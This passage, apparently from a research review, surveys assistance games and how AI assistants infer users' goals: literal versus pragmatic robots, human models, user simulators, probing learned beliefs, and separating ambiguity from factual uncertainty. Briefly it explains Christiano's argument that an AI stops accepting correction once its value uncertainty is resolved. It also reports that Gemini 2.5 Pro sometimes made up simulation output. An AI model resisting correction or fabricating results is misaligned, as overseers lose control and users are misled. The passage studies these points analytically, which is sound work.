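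*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a literal assistant leaves a person no way to get what she wants. A human and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The human places the third block and the robot the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

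The human wants the wide shape, so she puts her block beside the stack. A literal robot reasons that a person who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and that a person who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since she could place her two kinds of block in either order. If $b$ is the prior probability of the wide shape, the new probability is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

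With a prior of 0.25, this is only 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it with a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

The formula gives more than one half only when the prior is above 1/3. It already assumes a perfectly rational human, and mistakes would make her action weaker evidence. More generally, if $k$ actions are equally good for her goal and $m$ for the rival goal, an action that suits both can multiply the odds of her goal by at most $m/k$. When the same actions are best for both goals, the robot learns nothing from watching her.

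The paper's solution is a pragmatic robot, which models a person who takes into account how a literal robot would respond. The literal robot usually, but not always, chooses the better response. With moderate noise and a prior of 0.25, a person who wants the wide shape expects 0.80 from placing her block beside the stack and −0.24 from placing it on top. A person who wants the tall shape expects 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top, because a block on top removes the robot's uncertainty.

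People who want different shapes have different best actions, even though someone building the tall shape by herself wouldn't care about the order. If the person is fully rational, a pragmatic robot that sees her place a block beside the stack can conclude that she wants the wide shape, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. Signaling this way doesn't delay the work, because each block is also part of the shape.

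This reasoning depends on the imagined robot sometimes choosing the worse response. If it always chose the better one, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did, so she would have no reason to prefer one action over another, whichever shape she wanted. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the difference between her options shrinks. For priors below 1/3, the rationality she needs in order to signal clearly grows exponentially with the robot's reliability.

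### When people aren't teaching

A pragmatic robot does well here only if people who want the tall shape put their block on top. If they instead put it beside the stack half the time, as the literal model assumes, the robot will wrongly build the wide shape whenever they do. The table gives the average reward from the last two blocks when one person in four wants the wide shape and the robot always chooses the response that looks best.

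| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.25 | 2 |

A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person does best, but a pragmatic robot with a literal person does worst. Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds, allowing for ties, in every game with a shared reward. Let $V_{LP}$ be the expected reward when a literal robot works with a pedagogic person, and name the other pairs in the same way, with the robot's letter first and $P$ standing for both pragmatic and pedagogic. Then

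$$V_{PP} \ge V_{LP} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{PL}$$

The three inequalities follow from the definitions. The first holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So a robot that wrongly assumes the human is pedagogic never does better than one that wrongly assumes the human is literal.

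Which robot to build also depends on how many people teach, so the proof alone isn't enough to choose. In the block example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic. But if only one person in a hundred wants the wide shape, about 98 percent would have to be pedagogic for it to do better, because otherwise it would too often misread the many people who want the tall shape.

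An assistant that expects people to teach it can do much worse with people who don't. In a four-recipe version of the cooking game described earlier, Malik and colleagues found that simulated humans who taught got the right meal more than 90 percent of the time, even when they made mistakes. Rational humans who didn't teach got it about 70 percent of the time, and humans who neither taught nor acted rationally got it about 40 percent of the time. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that teaching is important.

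Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid to a goal, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules, and each robot had to infer the right one from the person's route. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn any points the learner then scored.

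As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot had no advantage over the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. It did slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways, or forget to. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people in the first group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70 percent of those in the second. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

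A human model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture fitted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot inferred the rules no more accurately. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts actions better is worse at inferring goals. People with goal A choose action 1 two thirds of the time, people with goal B choose action 3 two thirds of the time, and both choose action 2 the rest of the time. A model with exactly these proportions best predicts the nine observations in the example, but after action 2 it gives each goal a probability of one half.

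A second model wrongly says that people with goal B choose action 2 two thirds of the time. It predicts behaviour less accurately, but it infers goals better. On seeing action 2, it gives goal B a probability of two thirds, which is closer to the truth because goal B is twice as common in the data. The probability it gives to the correct goals across all nine observations is 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. The paper prints a lower figure for the second model, which would reverse the result, but the counts in the example give 0.148. The second model's error happens to cancel the assistant's mistaken assumption that the two goals are equally common. If the assistant knew how common they were, the accurate model would be better at both predicting behaviour and inferring goals. Designers have only approximations of how people behave and how common each goal is, so they have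 to test whether an assistant infers the right goals as well as whether its human model predicts behaviour.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of the human is inaccurate. In the block example, anyone can get the wide shape from the pragmatic robot by putting a block beside the stack, but nobody can get it from the literal robot. This argument is good if people use the same assistant often enough to learn how it responds, but it doesn't help someone who unintentionally misleads the robot the first time. The paper supports it with calculations rather than a study of people. Milli and Dragan draw the opposite design lesson, that a simple robot people can easily learn to teach may work better than one that tries to interpret their teaching.

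### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Designers can also learn the human model from recordings. Before training their final Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses as efficiently as possible. One of these, trained with PPO, received a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it approximately a Boltzmann human. Three learned to imitate five people from recordings of them building alone, building with an experienced player's help, or both. The last three used these imitation models to guide a search for good actions, a method called piKL.

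Cross-entropy in the table measures how badly a model predicted what real people did when building alone, so lower is better. The other columns show how much of a house each model had built after a given time.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
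| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning, solo sessions | 2.18 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| Imitation and planning, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Imitation and planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The approximately Boltzmann player was the worst predictor. After five minutes it had almost finished the house, when real people had built less than half, so an assistant trained with it would learn to help a partner who hardly needs help. The imitation models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate, because each mistake puts the model in situations that the recordings don't cover. Planning corrected most of the slowness but made the predictions slightly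 less accurate.

They also trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The models that combined imitation and planning generally produced the best assistants, even though pure imitation predicted people's actions slightly better. This fits Milli and Dragan's point that the human model that predicts best is not necessarily the most useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition assumes that a person's next action depends only on the current state and the goal. But an imitation model predicted people's actions better when it had a memory of earlier steps. They suggest that memory also lets one model represent players of different skill, because earlier moves show what kind of player it is imitating. None of the eight models explicitly plans what to teach the assistant, though those trained on recordings of assisted sessions may have learned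 some teaching behavior.

### Simulated users

For conversations, researchers use a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's messages, because no formula gives the probability that a person who wants a shorter report will type "make it punchier". An assistant trained this way learns from many simulated conversations which responses work after which messages, rather than applying Bayes' rule to an explicit human model. If the simulated users don't write like real people, the assistant will learn habits that don't suit real people.

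Most simulators are chat models instructed to play a user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared such simulators with people in 909 real conversations about mathematics problems and writing tasks. The 107 human participants averaged 16 words per message in the mathematics conversations. GPT-4o averaged 90 when it played the user and reasoned before each message, and its messages were too polite and explained too much. A real student is more likely to send a fragment, ignore mathematical notation or ask the tutor to repeat something.

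Dou and colleagues also examined whether simulators could replace people when developers compare assistants. They grouped conversations by assistant and type of task, and checked whether the groups that people rated highly also scored well with simulated users. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the basic simulator reached 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. Giving it a detailed profile of each user raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3 percent of the cost of the human conversations.

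The profiles came from real users' conversations, so a developer needs records of people's chats to simulate them this way. Adding more detail to a profile didn't always help. The best profile for mathematics described only how the user interacts, and the simulators followed fewer of the instructions about interaction when the profile also covered other traits. There is also no typical user to imitate. When two people worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5 percent of the time.

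A user simulator that ranks assistants reasonably well may still be a poor choice for training them, because training adapts the assistant to whatever the simulator does, while evaluation only requires putting assistants in the right order. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same.

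Each simulated user had a goal taken from a real conversation in WildChat, such as rewriting a text concisely. The assistant couldn't see the goal, but two judge models could, and they scored each conversation after at most five exchanges. This setup closely resembles the scheme Laidlaw and colleagues sketched for language models, except that the judges scored the quality of the responses rather than whether the assistant completed the task.

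The basic simulator was a 14-billion-parameter chat model instructed to play the user. Another version opened with a real user's first message, and a third followed persona descriptions, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. For comparison, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on real users' messages from WildChat.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person chatted with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose the better response each time, and continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

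- The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the initial assistant (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no detectable benefit.
- The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the initial assistant (54.3 to 61.8).
- It also won 57.3 percent against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator (53.4 to 61.1).

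Suh and colleagues tested more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Other language models check the assistant's final response against a list of requirements. The table shows win rates against the initial assistant, which met 51.1 percent of the requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, basic, 14B | 55.4% | 53.6% |
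| Role-play, real opening message, 14B | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, personas, 14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play, personas, newer 14B model | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Role-play, personas, newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Personas and real opening messages helped, but even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the largest role-playing one. Using a larger or newer model for role-play made no significant difference, whereas the largest fine-tuned simulator was clearly better than the other two. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without writing more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in real messages.

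Testing with the role-playing simulator also made the assistant trained with it look much better than it was. The judges scored that assistant's conversations with the simulator 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with every simulator, including one that was fine-tuned on later conversations and used to train neither assistant. Developers who test an assistant only with the simulator used to train it would therefore miss most of the problem.

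The gains were largest in creative writing and close to zero in mathematics and coding, where Suh and colleagues think success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. All the assistants in the main comparisons had only 3 billion parameters, and the human study covered only writing. That study measured which responses people preferred, so it doesn't show whether the preferred assistant was better at working out an unclear goal or asking about it.

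Fine-tuned simulators usually write messages without rating the user's satisfaction, so training needs a separate judge. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had the simulator do both. Before each message, it writes a private note with the user's thoughts about the last response and a rating from 1 to 5. They reason that people often rephrase a request or give up without complaining. In the WildChat data, users criticised the assistant in only about 14 percent of turns and praised it in about 1 percent.

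WildChat doesn't record private thoughts, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations. They checked the simulators' ratings against those of real people in SimulatorArena. The ratings from a 12-billion-parameter simulator had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, compared with 0.30 for a model of the same size that was only told to play the user. These correlations are lower than those in SimulatorArena partly because they are calculated over individual conversations instead of group averages. At 27 billion parameters, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

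Naous and colleagues also used the simulator's ratings to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. It met 41.4 percent of WildBench's requirements, up from 28.8 percent before training. With the same simulator but a separate judge, it met 41.1 percent. Using the simulator's own ratings took less than half the computation. An assistant trained with a basic role-playing simulator that supplied its own ratings met 40.5 percent, so the new simulator's advantage was small in this test, which involved no human users.

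The private notes cover only what a user could realistically notice, which makes the simulator more like a person. But rewards based on its ratings lack a safeguard that Laidlaw and colleagues include in their sketch, where a judge who knows the task can catch faults that the user misses.

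## Whether the theory applies to learned language models

Training a language model with simulated users resembles an assistance game, but the trained model doesn't necessarily work as the theory describes. An assistance-game agent chooses its actions based on its belief about the user's goal, whereas training produces a language model's internal computation without anyone designing it.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks assistance games are mostly irrelevant to deep learning (the training of large neural networks), though he is only moderately confident. Rohin Shah disagrees, but he works on assistance games less than he used to.

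Part of the dispute arises because "assistance game" can refer to three things. It can be a specification, a standard for what a good assistant would do, as in the Portland calculations. It can be a training environment, in which a program draws a hidden goal, simulates the human and scores the assistant by that goal. Or it can be a description of the finished model, according to which the model actually computes a belief about the user and uses it to weigh its actions. Shah thinks assistance games address what an AI system should do and deep learning addresses how to make it do that, so he sees no obstacle to using deep learning to solve an assistance game.

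### Shah's objections

Algorithms for assistance games usually need an explicit probability distribution over a large space of rewards. Shah thinks researchers lack good techniques for this and will probably build artificial general intelligence before they find any. AssistanceZero did it for Minecraft houses by predicting each cell separately, which wouldn't work for most written requests.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to program the belief in directly. A training environment requires much less, because the program only has to draw one goal at a time. Suh and colleagues, for example, drew goals from recorded conversations. But the collection of goals still acts as a prior, so the assistant gets no practice with goals missing from the collection.

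Shah's main objection is that training selects a model by its behaviour on the training examples, and many different programs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the examples are requests for flight bookings and weather forecasts that say only "Portland", without specifying which one, and the payoffs are those used earlier. A model that estimates the probability of each city and weighs the stakes will ask before booking and give the forecast at once. A model that has only learned to ask about flights and answer about weather will do the same, so both get the same score.

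The two models differ when a user wants a ticket she can cancel for free. If a wrong booking is worth only −1, the payoffs are the same as for the forecast, so booking at once is better than asking. The model with a belief books, while the model with the simple rule still asks. If another user needs the forecast to decide whether to move a wedding indoors, the model with the simple rule answers when it should ask, which is more harmful than asking unnecessarily.

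This objection applies to the assistance game as a description of a trained model. It also limits what developers can infer from success in a training environment, because the proofs about asking and deferring cover agents that reason in a particular way, and a high score doesn't show that a model reasons that way. The game can still serve as a specification, since a specification sets a standard for behaviour and leaves open how a model meets it.

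A defender of the theory can reply that the game only needs to supply the training objective. If the training examples also include refundable tickets and weddings, the simple rule scores worse. A model that estimates probabilities and stakes then does better than one with a growing list of special cases. More varied training rules out more of the bad programs, though it cannot guarantee that only the right one is left.

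Shah worries that safety margins are narrow, so that a slightly wrong human model might be enough for a catastrophe. This worry has little to do with deep learning. It applies to a specification as soon as someone fills in the human model, and to a training environment because the simulated user is a human model. The danger seems greatest if the AI learns only from what people do, since little of what a person does on a given day shows which distant futures she would prefer. Shah replies that a realistic system would also learn from what people tell it. Chat assistants have an advantage over the robots in the early papers in this respect, because their users talk to them.

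### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, objects to relying on uncertainty about utility at all. As in the argument about fully updated deference, this uncertainty no longer makes an AI accept correction once the AI has absorbed all the evidence. Designers therefore still need a method of learning values that would give the right answer with unlimited data, and many of them want AI that accepts correction because they don't expect to find such a method.

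Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to infer what a person wants from unlimited data about their behavior, and he argues that even this is hard. Suppose a user always books the first flight on a list that always starts with the cheapest. She may care about price, or she may never read past the first line. More bookings from such lists wouldn't show which, so the assistant also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes.

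The Boltzmann model shows how far the problem extends. It makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, and

$$\frac{Q}{\tau} = \frac{-Q}{-\tau}$$

so a person who tends to pick what she values behaves exactly like a person with the opposite values who tends to pick what she hates. Nobody believes the second account, but the data can't exclude it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't exclude it either.

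Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum thread *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, similarly objects that a rule for converging on a good goal only restates the problem of specifying one. He calls the uncertainty "a red herring".

Christiano also doubts that uncertainty would prevent the worst outcomes, because an AI would almost certainly know that people don't want to be killed. Shah finds this reassuring, since a model of humans would have to be very wrong to miss it. The two points are compatible because the protection Shah describes comes from the AI's knowledge of what people want, not from its uncertainty.

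According to Christiano, Stuart Russell answers that AI may never need to reach the limit of unlimited data. If cognitive science keeps up with AI, designers will always have a model of humans that is good enough for the systems they have at the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief transition, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

His objections are serious if the game is meant as a complete solution to alignment, because the hard part is modeling the human, and the game doesn't specify how to do that. They matter much less when an assistant has to decide whether to ask which Portland a user means, because after one short message it can still gather much more evidence about what the user wants.

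### How a network could learn a belief

A network can learn something like a belief without anyone building one into it. Suppose that 80 percent of the people in the training data who type a bare "Portland" turn out to want Oregon. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. If it gives Oregon a probability of $q$, the average penalty is

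$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1 - q)$$

When the true probability is 0.8, the expected log loss is lowest, at 0.50, if the model's estimate $q$ is also 0.8. An overconfident model with $q$ at 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.93. Training on outcomes therefore rewards a model for matching its confidence to the true probability.

More generally, if a hidden fact $z$ such as the user's goal shapes a text, the best prediction of the next token is

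$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})$$

and the last factor is a Bayesian belief about $z$. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning, uses this formula to explain how language models pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes a related argument from training on many tasks, because the predictor that adapts fastest on average is the Bayesian one.

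These arguments describe an ideal predictor, and real models fall short of it. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, even when a Bayesian predictor would ignore that order. Later stages of training also may not preserve the right amount of uncertainty.

### Bayesian teaching

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models update their beliefs about a user. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the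 assistant on 100 new sets of flights without giving it the answers.

The Bayesian Assistant, a program written for comparison, starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen differently. It was right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45 to 51 percent and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40 to 42. People who took the assistant's role went from 39 to 47 percent. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

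Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways. In oracle teaching, a model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, it imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations. The models were not fine-tuned on hotels or web shopping, and the columns for those tasks give results after the final round. Choosing at random would get 33 percent of the flights right.

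| Model | Fine-tuning | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
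| Qwen 2.5 7B | Oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from the oracle's correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had hypothesised that the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain. The result also makes statistical sense, because the guesses depend only on information the model has. The oracle's early answers depend on preferences that the conversation hasn't yet revealed, so they look partly random to the model.

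Assistance games used for training normally score the assistant by the true goal, which is closer to oracle teaching than to Bayesian teaching. A model trained this way may need many more examples to learn the same belief. The transfer to web shopping, where users want real products with features such as machine washability, is probably the most useful result, because developers can't write a Bayesian teacher for most real tasks.

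The researchers also tested the models on choices by 500 people. The original models predicted these fairly well from the start, because most people have predictable preferences, such as for cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The models trained with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they predicted the choices better than the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and a program that rules out a set of preferences after one inconsistent choice can't restore it if that choice was a mistake. So when the model of the human was wrong, a network's approximate beliefs worked better than the exact calculation, which is modest evidence against the worry about narrow margins.

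The assistant could not ask questions in any of these tests. The tests show that a model can learn to update on a user's choices, but not that it can tell when a question is worth asking.

### Whether the model uses its belief

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the Gemma models from this study. The model trained with Bayesian teaching chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the one trained with oracle teaching did so 69 percent of the time. The researchers then fitted probes, which are simple formulas for estimating the Bayesian Assistant's belief from a network's internal activations. The probes worked for both fine-tuned models, but better for the one trained with Bayesian teaching.

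A probe can find a belief that doesn't affect the model's choice, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed the belief. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations that strongly indicated a preference, such as one for cheap flights, and mixed the average into other conversations. If a model uses its belief, its recommendation should change only when the Bayesian Assistant's would. A model that ignored the change would score about 50 percent on this test. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77 percent, and the one with oracle teaching scored 52 percent.

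The second model therefore had a partly accurate belief but hardly used it. When the researchers fed its decoded belief into an exact expected-utility calculation, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose from 69 to 78 percent. For the model with Bayesian teaching, the same step raised agreement only from 84 to 86 percent.

This supports Shah's point that training on a task doesn't determine how a network solves it. The two models had the same starting weights, task and fine-tuning procedure, and only the training signal differed. The result also shows that researchers can sometimes find out which kind of program a network has learned, at least when they know the correct belief and can compare it with the network's. However, one model also performed better, so this isn't a pure case of different programs producing identical behaviour.

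Even the better model doesn't appear to update step by step as the theory describes. When the researchers restricted information flow so that each round could build only on the previous round's belief, agreement fell from 84 to 56 percent. When they made the model combine the evidence all at once, agreement fell to 68 percent. The model seems to rely more on gathering evidence from the whole conversation, but neither account fits well.

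*BayesBench* (2026) found a similar gap in a film recommendation task. Models received 50 ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. They could infer useful information about the user's type but didn't reliably use it to predict how the user would rate another film.

Newer models calculate probabilities much more accurately when they can reason at length before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented classification problem with eight kinds of protein. The prompt included the prior and a full statistical description of the possible experiments. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, they calculated almost exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. In a harder version with no exact formula,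 Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the output. With access to Python, it wrote a simulation and did as well as the ideal.

Current models can therefore update beliefs well when someone supplies the prior and the likelihoods. But nobody tells an assistant how likely a user who means Portland, Maine, is to type only "Portland". The assistant has to supply its own model of how people phrase requests, and the protein study doesn't test that. The invented simulation results are also a reason not to treat a written calculation as proof that the model's belief came from it.

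### Whether there is a fixed goal to learn

The argument so far has assumed that the user has a goal $\theta$ and that the difficulty is learning it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge that assumption by criticising what they call the preferentist approach, which represents people's values as a utility or reward function, treats rationality as maximising that function, and aligns AI by satisfying it.

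One argument is that people's values may have no common scale. A user choosing between a job near her ageing parents and a better one abroad may not rank either above the other. If she valued them exactly equally, an extra $1,000 on one salary would settle the choice, but it may not. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An assistance-game agent would treat her hesitation as noise and might keep asking questions to learn how she trades one value off against the other, even though she has no fixed trade-off between them.

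They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go. A user who asks an assistant to shorten a report may not have thought about whether she wants a summary. If the assistant suggests one, she may agree because of the suggestion. An assistant using Bayes' rule would treat her reply as evidence of a goal she had all along. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if a system can shape what people come to want, a measure of how well it satisfies those wants can't distinguish respecting people's agency from successfully steering them. The original game avoids this problem only by assuming that $\theta$ never changes.

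Designers can address some of these criticisms within an assistance game. They can let $\theta$ encode rules of conduct as well as tastes, and can include the history in the state so that the reward depends on what happened earlier. Values without a common scale are harder to represent because the reward is a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that leave some options unranked.

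Hardly any of this matters for a flight to Portland, since the user knows which city she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They propose aligning general assistants with the ideal of a good assistant, under standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on. Their criticism also applies to RLHF and DPO, so it is no reason to prefer the chat pipeline to assistance games. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their models are closer to the proposal, although the companies largely set those rules themselves. An assistant that follows such a standard would still often need to ask what a user means.

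### Several people to serve

The basic game also has only one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different rewards and maximises some combination of those rewards, such as their sum. Each person wants the best outcome for themselves, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and people may have reason to mislead the robot.

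Suppose Ana and Ben are taking a trip together. Oregon is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, while Maine is worth 8 to Ana and 5 to Ben. An assistant that maximises the sum of their values picks Maine, for a total of 13. If Ana pretends that Maine is worth nothing to her, the assistant picks Oregon, so she gains 2 and Ben loses 5.

Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem from voting theory to show that designers can't generally remove people's incentive to mislead the robot. The result applies when people care much more about what the robot does later than about the actions they take to teach it. In that case, a rule that doesn't involve chance can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if the robot is limited to two possible outcomes or one person decides the outcome. People have less reason to mislead the robot if doing so immediately leaves them worse off, for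 instance because they are operating it themselves and a misleading move earns them less.

A deployed chat assistant also answers to several parties: the developer that trained the model, often an operator (a business that builds a product on it), and the user. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly rank these parties' authority in that order instead of adding up their rewards. If the developer and operator decide in advance what the assistant may do, and the user chooses freely within those limits, she has no reason to misstate what she wants. She may still gain by lying about who she is if the limits depend on that.

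The ranking adds a kind of uncertainty that asking the user can't resolve. Suppose a travel company tells its assistant to recommend partner airlines, and a user asks for the cheapest flight to Portland, which a non-partner airline sells. The assistant may not know whether the company would object to it mentioning that fare. Asking the user wouldn't help because she doesn't know either, and nobody from the company is in the conversation. The assistant has to rely on the company's instructions and on a prior about what operators usually want. The developer can supply that prior in its written rules.

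## Measuring ambiguity and choosing a question at run time

A developer who can't retrain a model can still build a procedure around it that runs when a user's message arrives, estimates what the request might mean, and picks a question to ask. The procedure has to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the facts, because the user can usually resolve only the first.

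### Doubt about the request and doubt about the facts

Suppose a developer has a model answer "Who is the mayor of Portland?" ten times. Eight answers name the mayor of Portland, Oregon, and two name the mayor of Portland, Maine. A common measure of this spread is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with the $i$-th meaning. Another model usually groups the answers by meaning first, so that two wordings of the same name count as one answer. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.72 bits.

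Suppose instead that the question is about Portland, Oregon, and the model isn't sure who won the last election. Eight answers name one person and two name another, so the entropy is again 0.72 bits. The user can't help this time, but a web search could. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know the answer.

Answers can also vary because a request has several good answers. If a user asks for an example of a desert animal and the model gives eight equally good answers equally often, the entropy is 3 bits. A clarifying question isn't worth asking, because any of the answers will do.

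*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. Each measure was scored on how well it picked out the responses to reject, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The entropy of grouped answers had an average score of 0.59 on the clear questions, compared with 0.43 on questions with several valid answers and 0.44 on a mix of ambiguous and clear questions.

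Uncertainty scores rose when a question had several valid answers, even if the response was correct. Ambiguous questions scored lower than clear questions that the models answered wrongly, because the models consistently used one interpretation. An assistant that asks whenever entropy is high could therefore ask an unnecessary question about desert animals but fail to ask which Portland the user means.

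Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, likewise found that existing measures perform close to chance on ambiguous data. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* adds that most of them measure how consistent a model is, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer looks certain.

### Clarify first, then compare

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate the two kinds of doubt. A model writes several clarified versions of the request, such as one for each Portland, and then answers each version. The ambiguity is the entropy of all the answers pooled together, minus the average entropy of the answers to each clarified version:

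$$\text{ambiguity} = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $c$ is a clarification and $Y$ is the answer. The table applies this to the mayors, again with a probability of 0.8 for Oregon.

| Case | Pooled entropy | Average after clarifying | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
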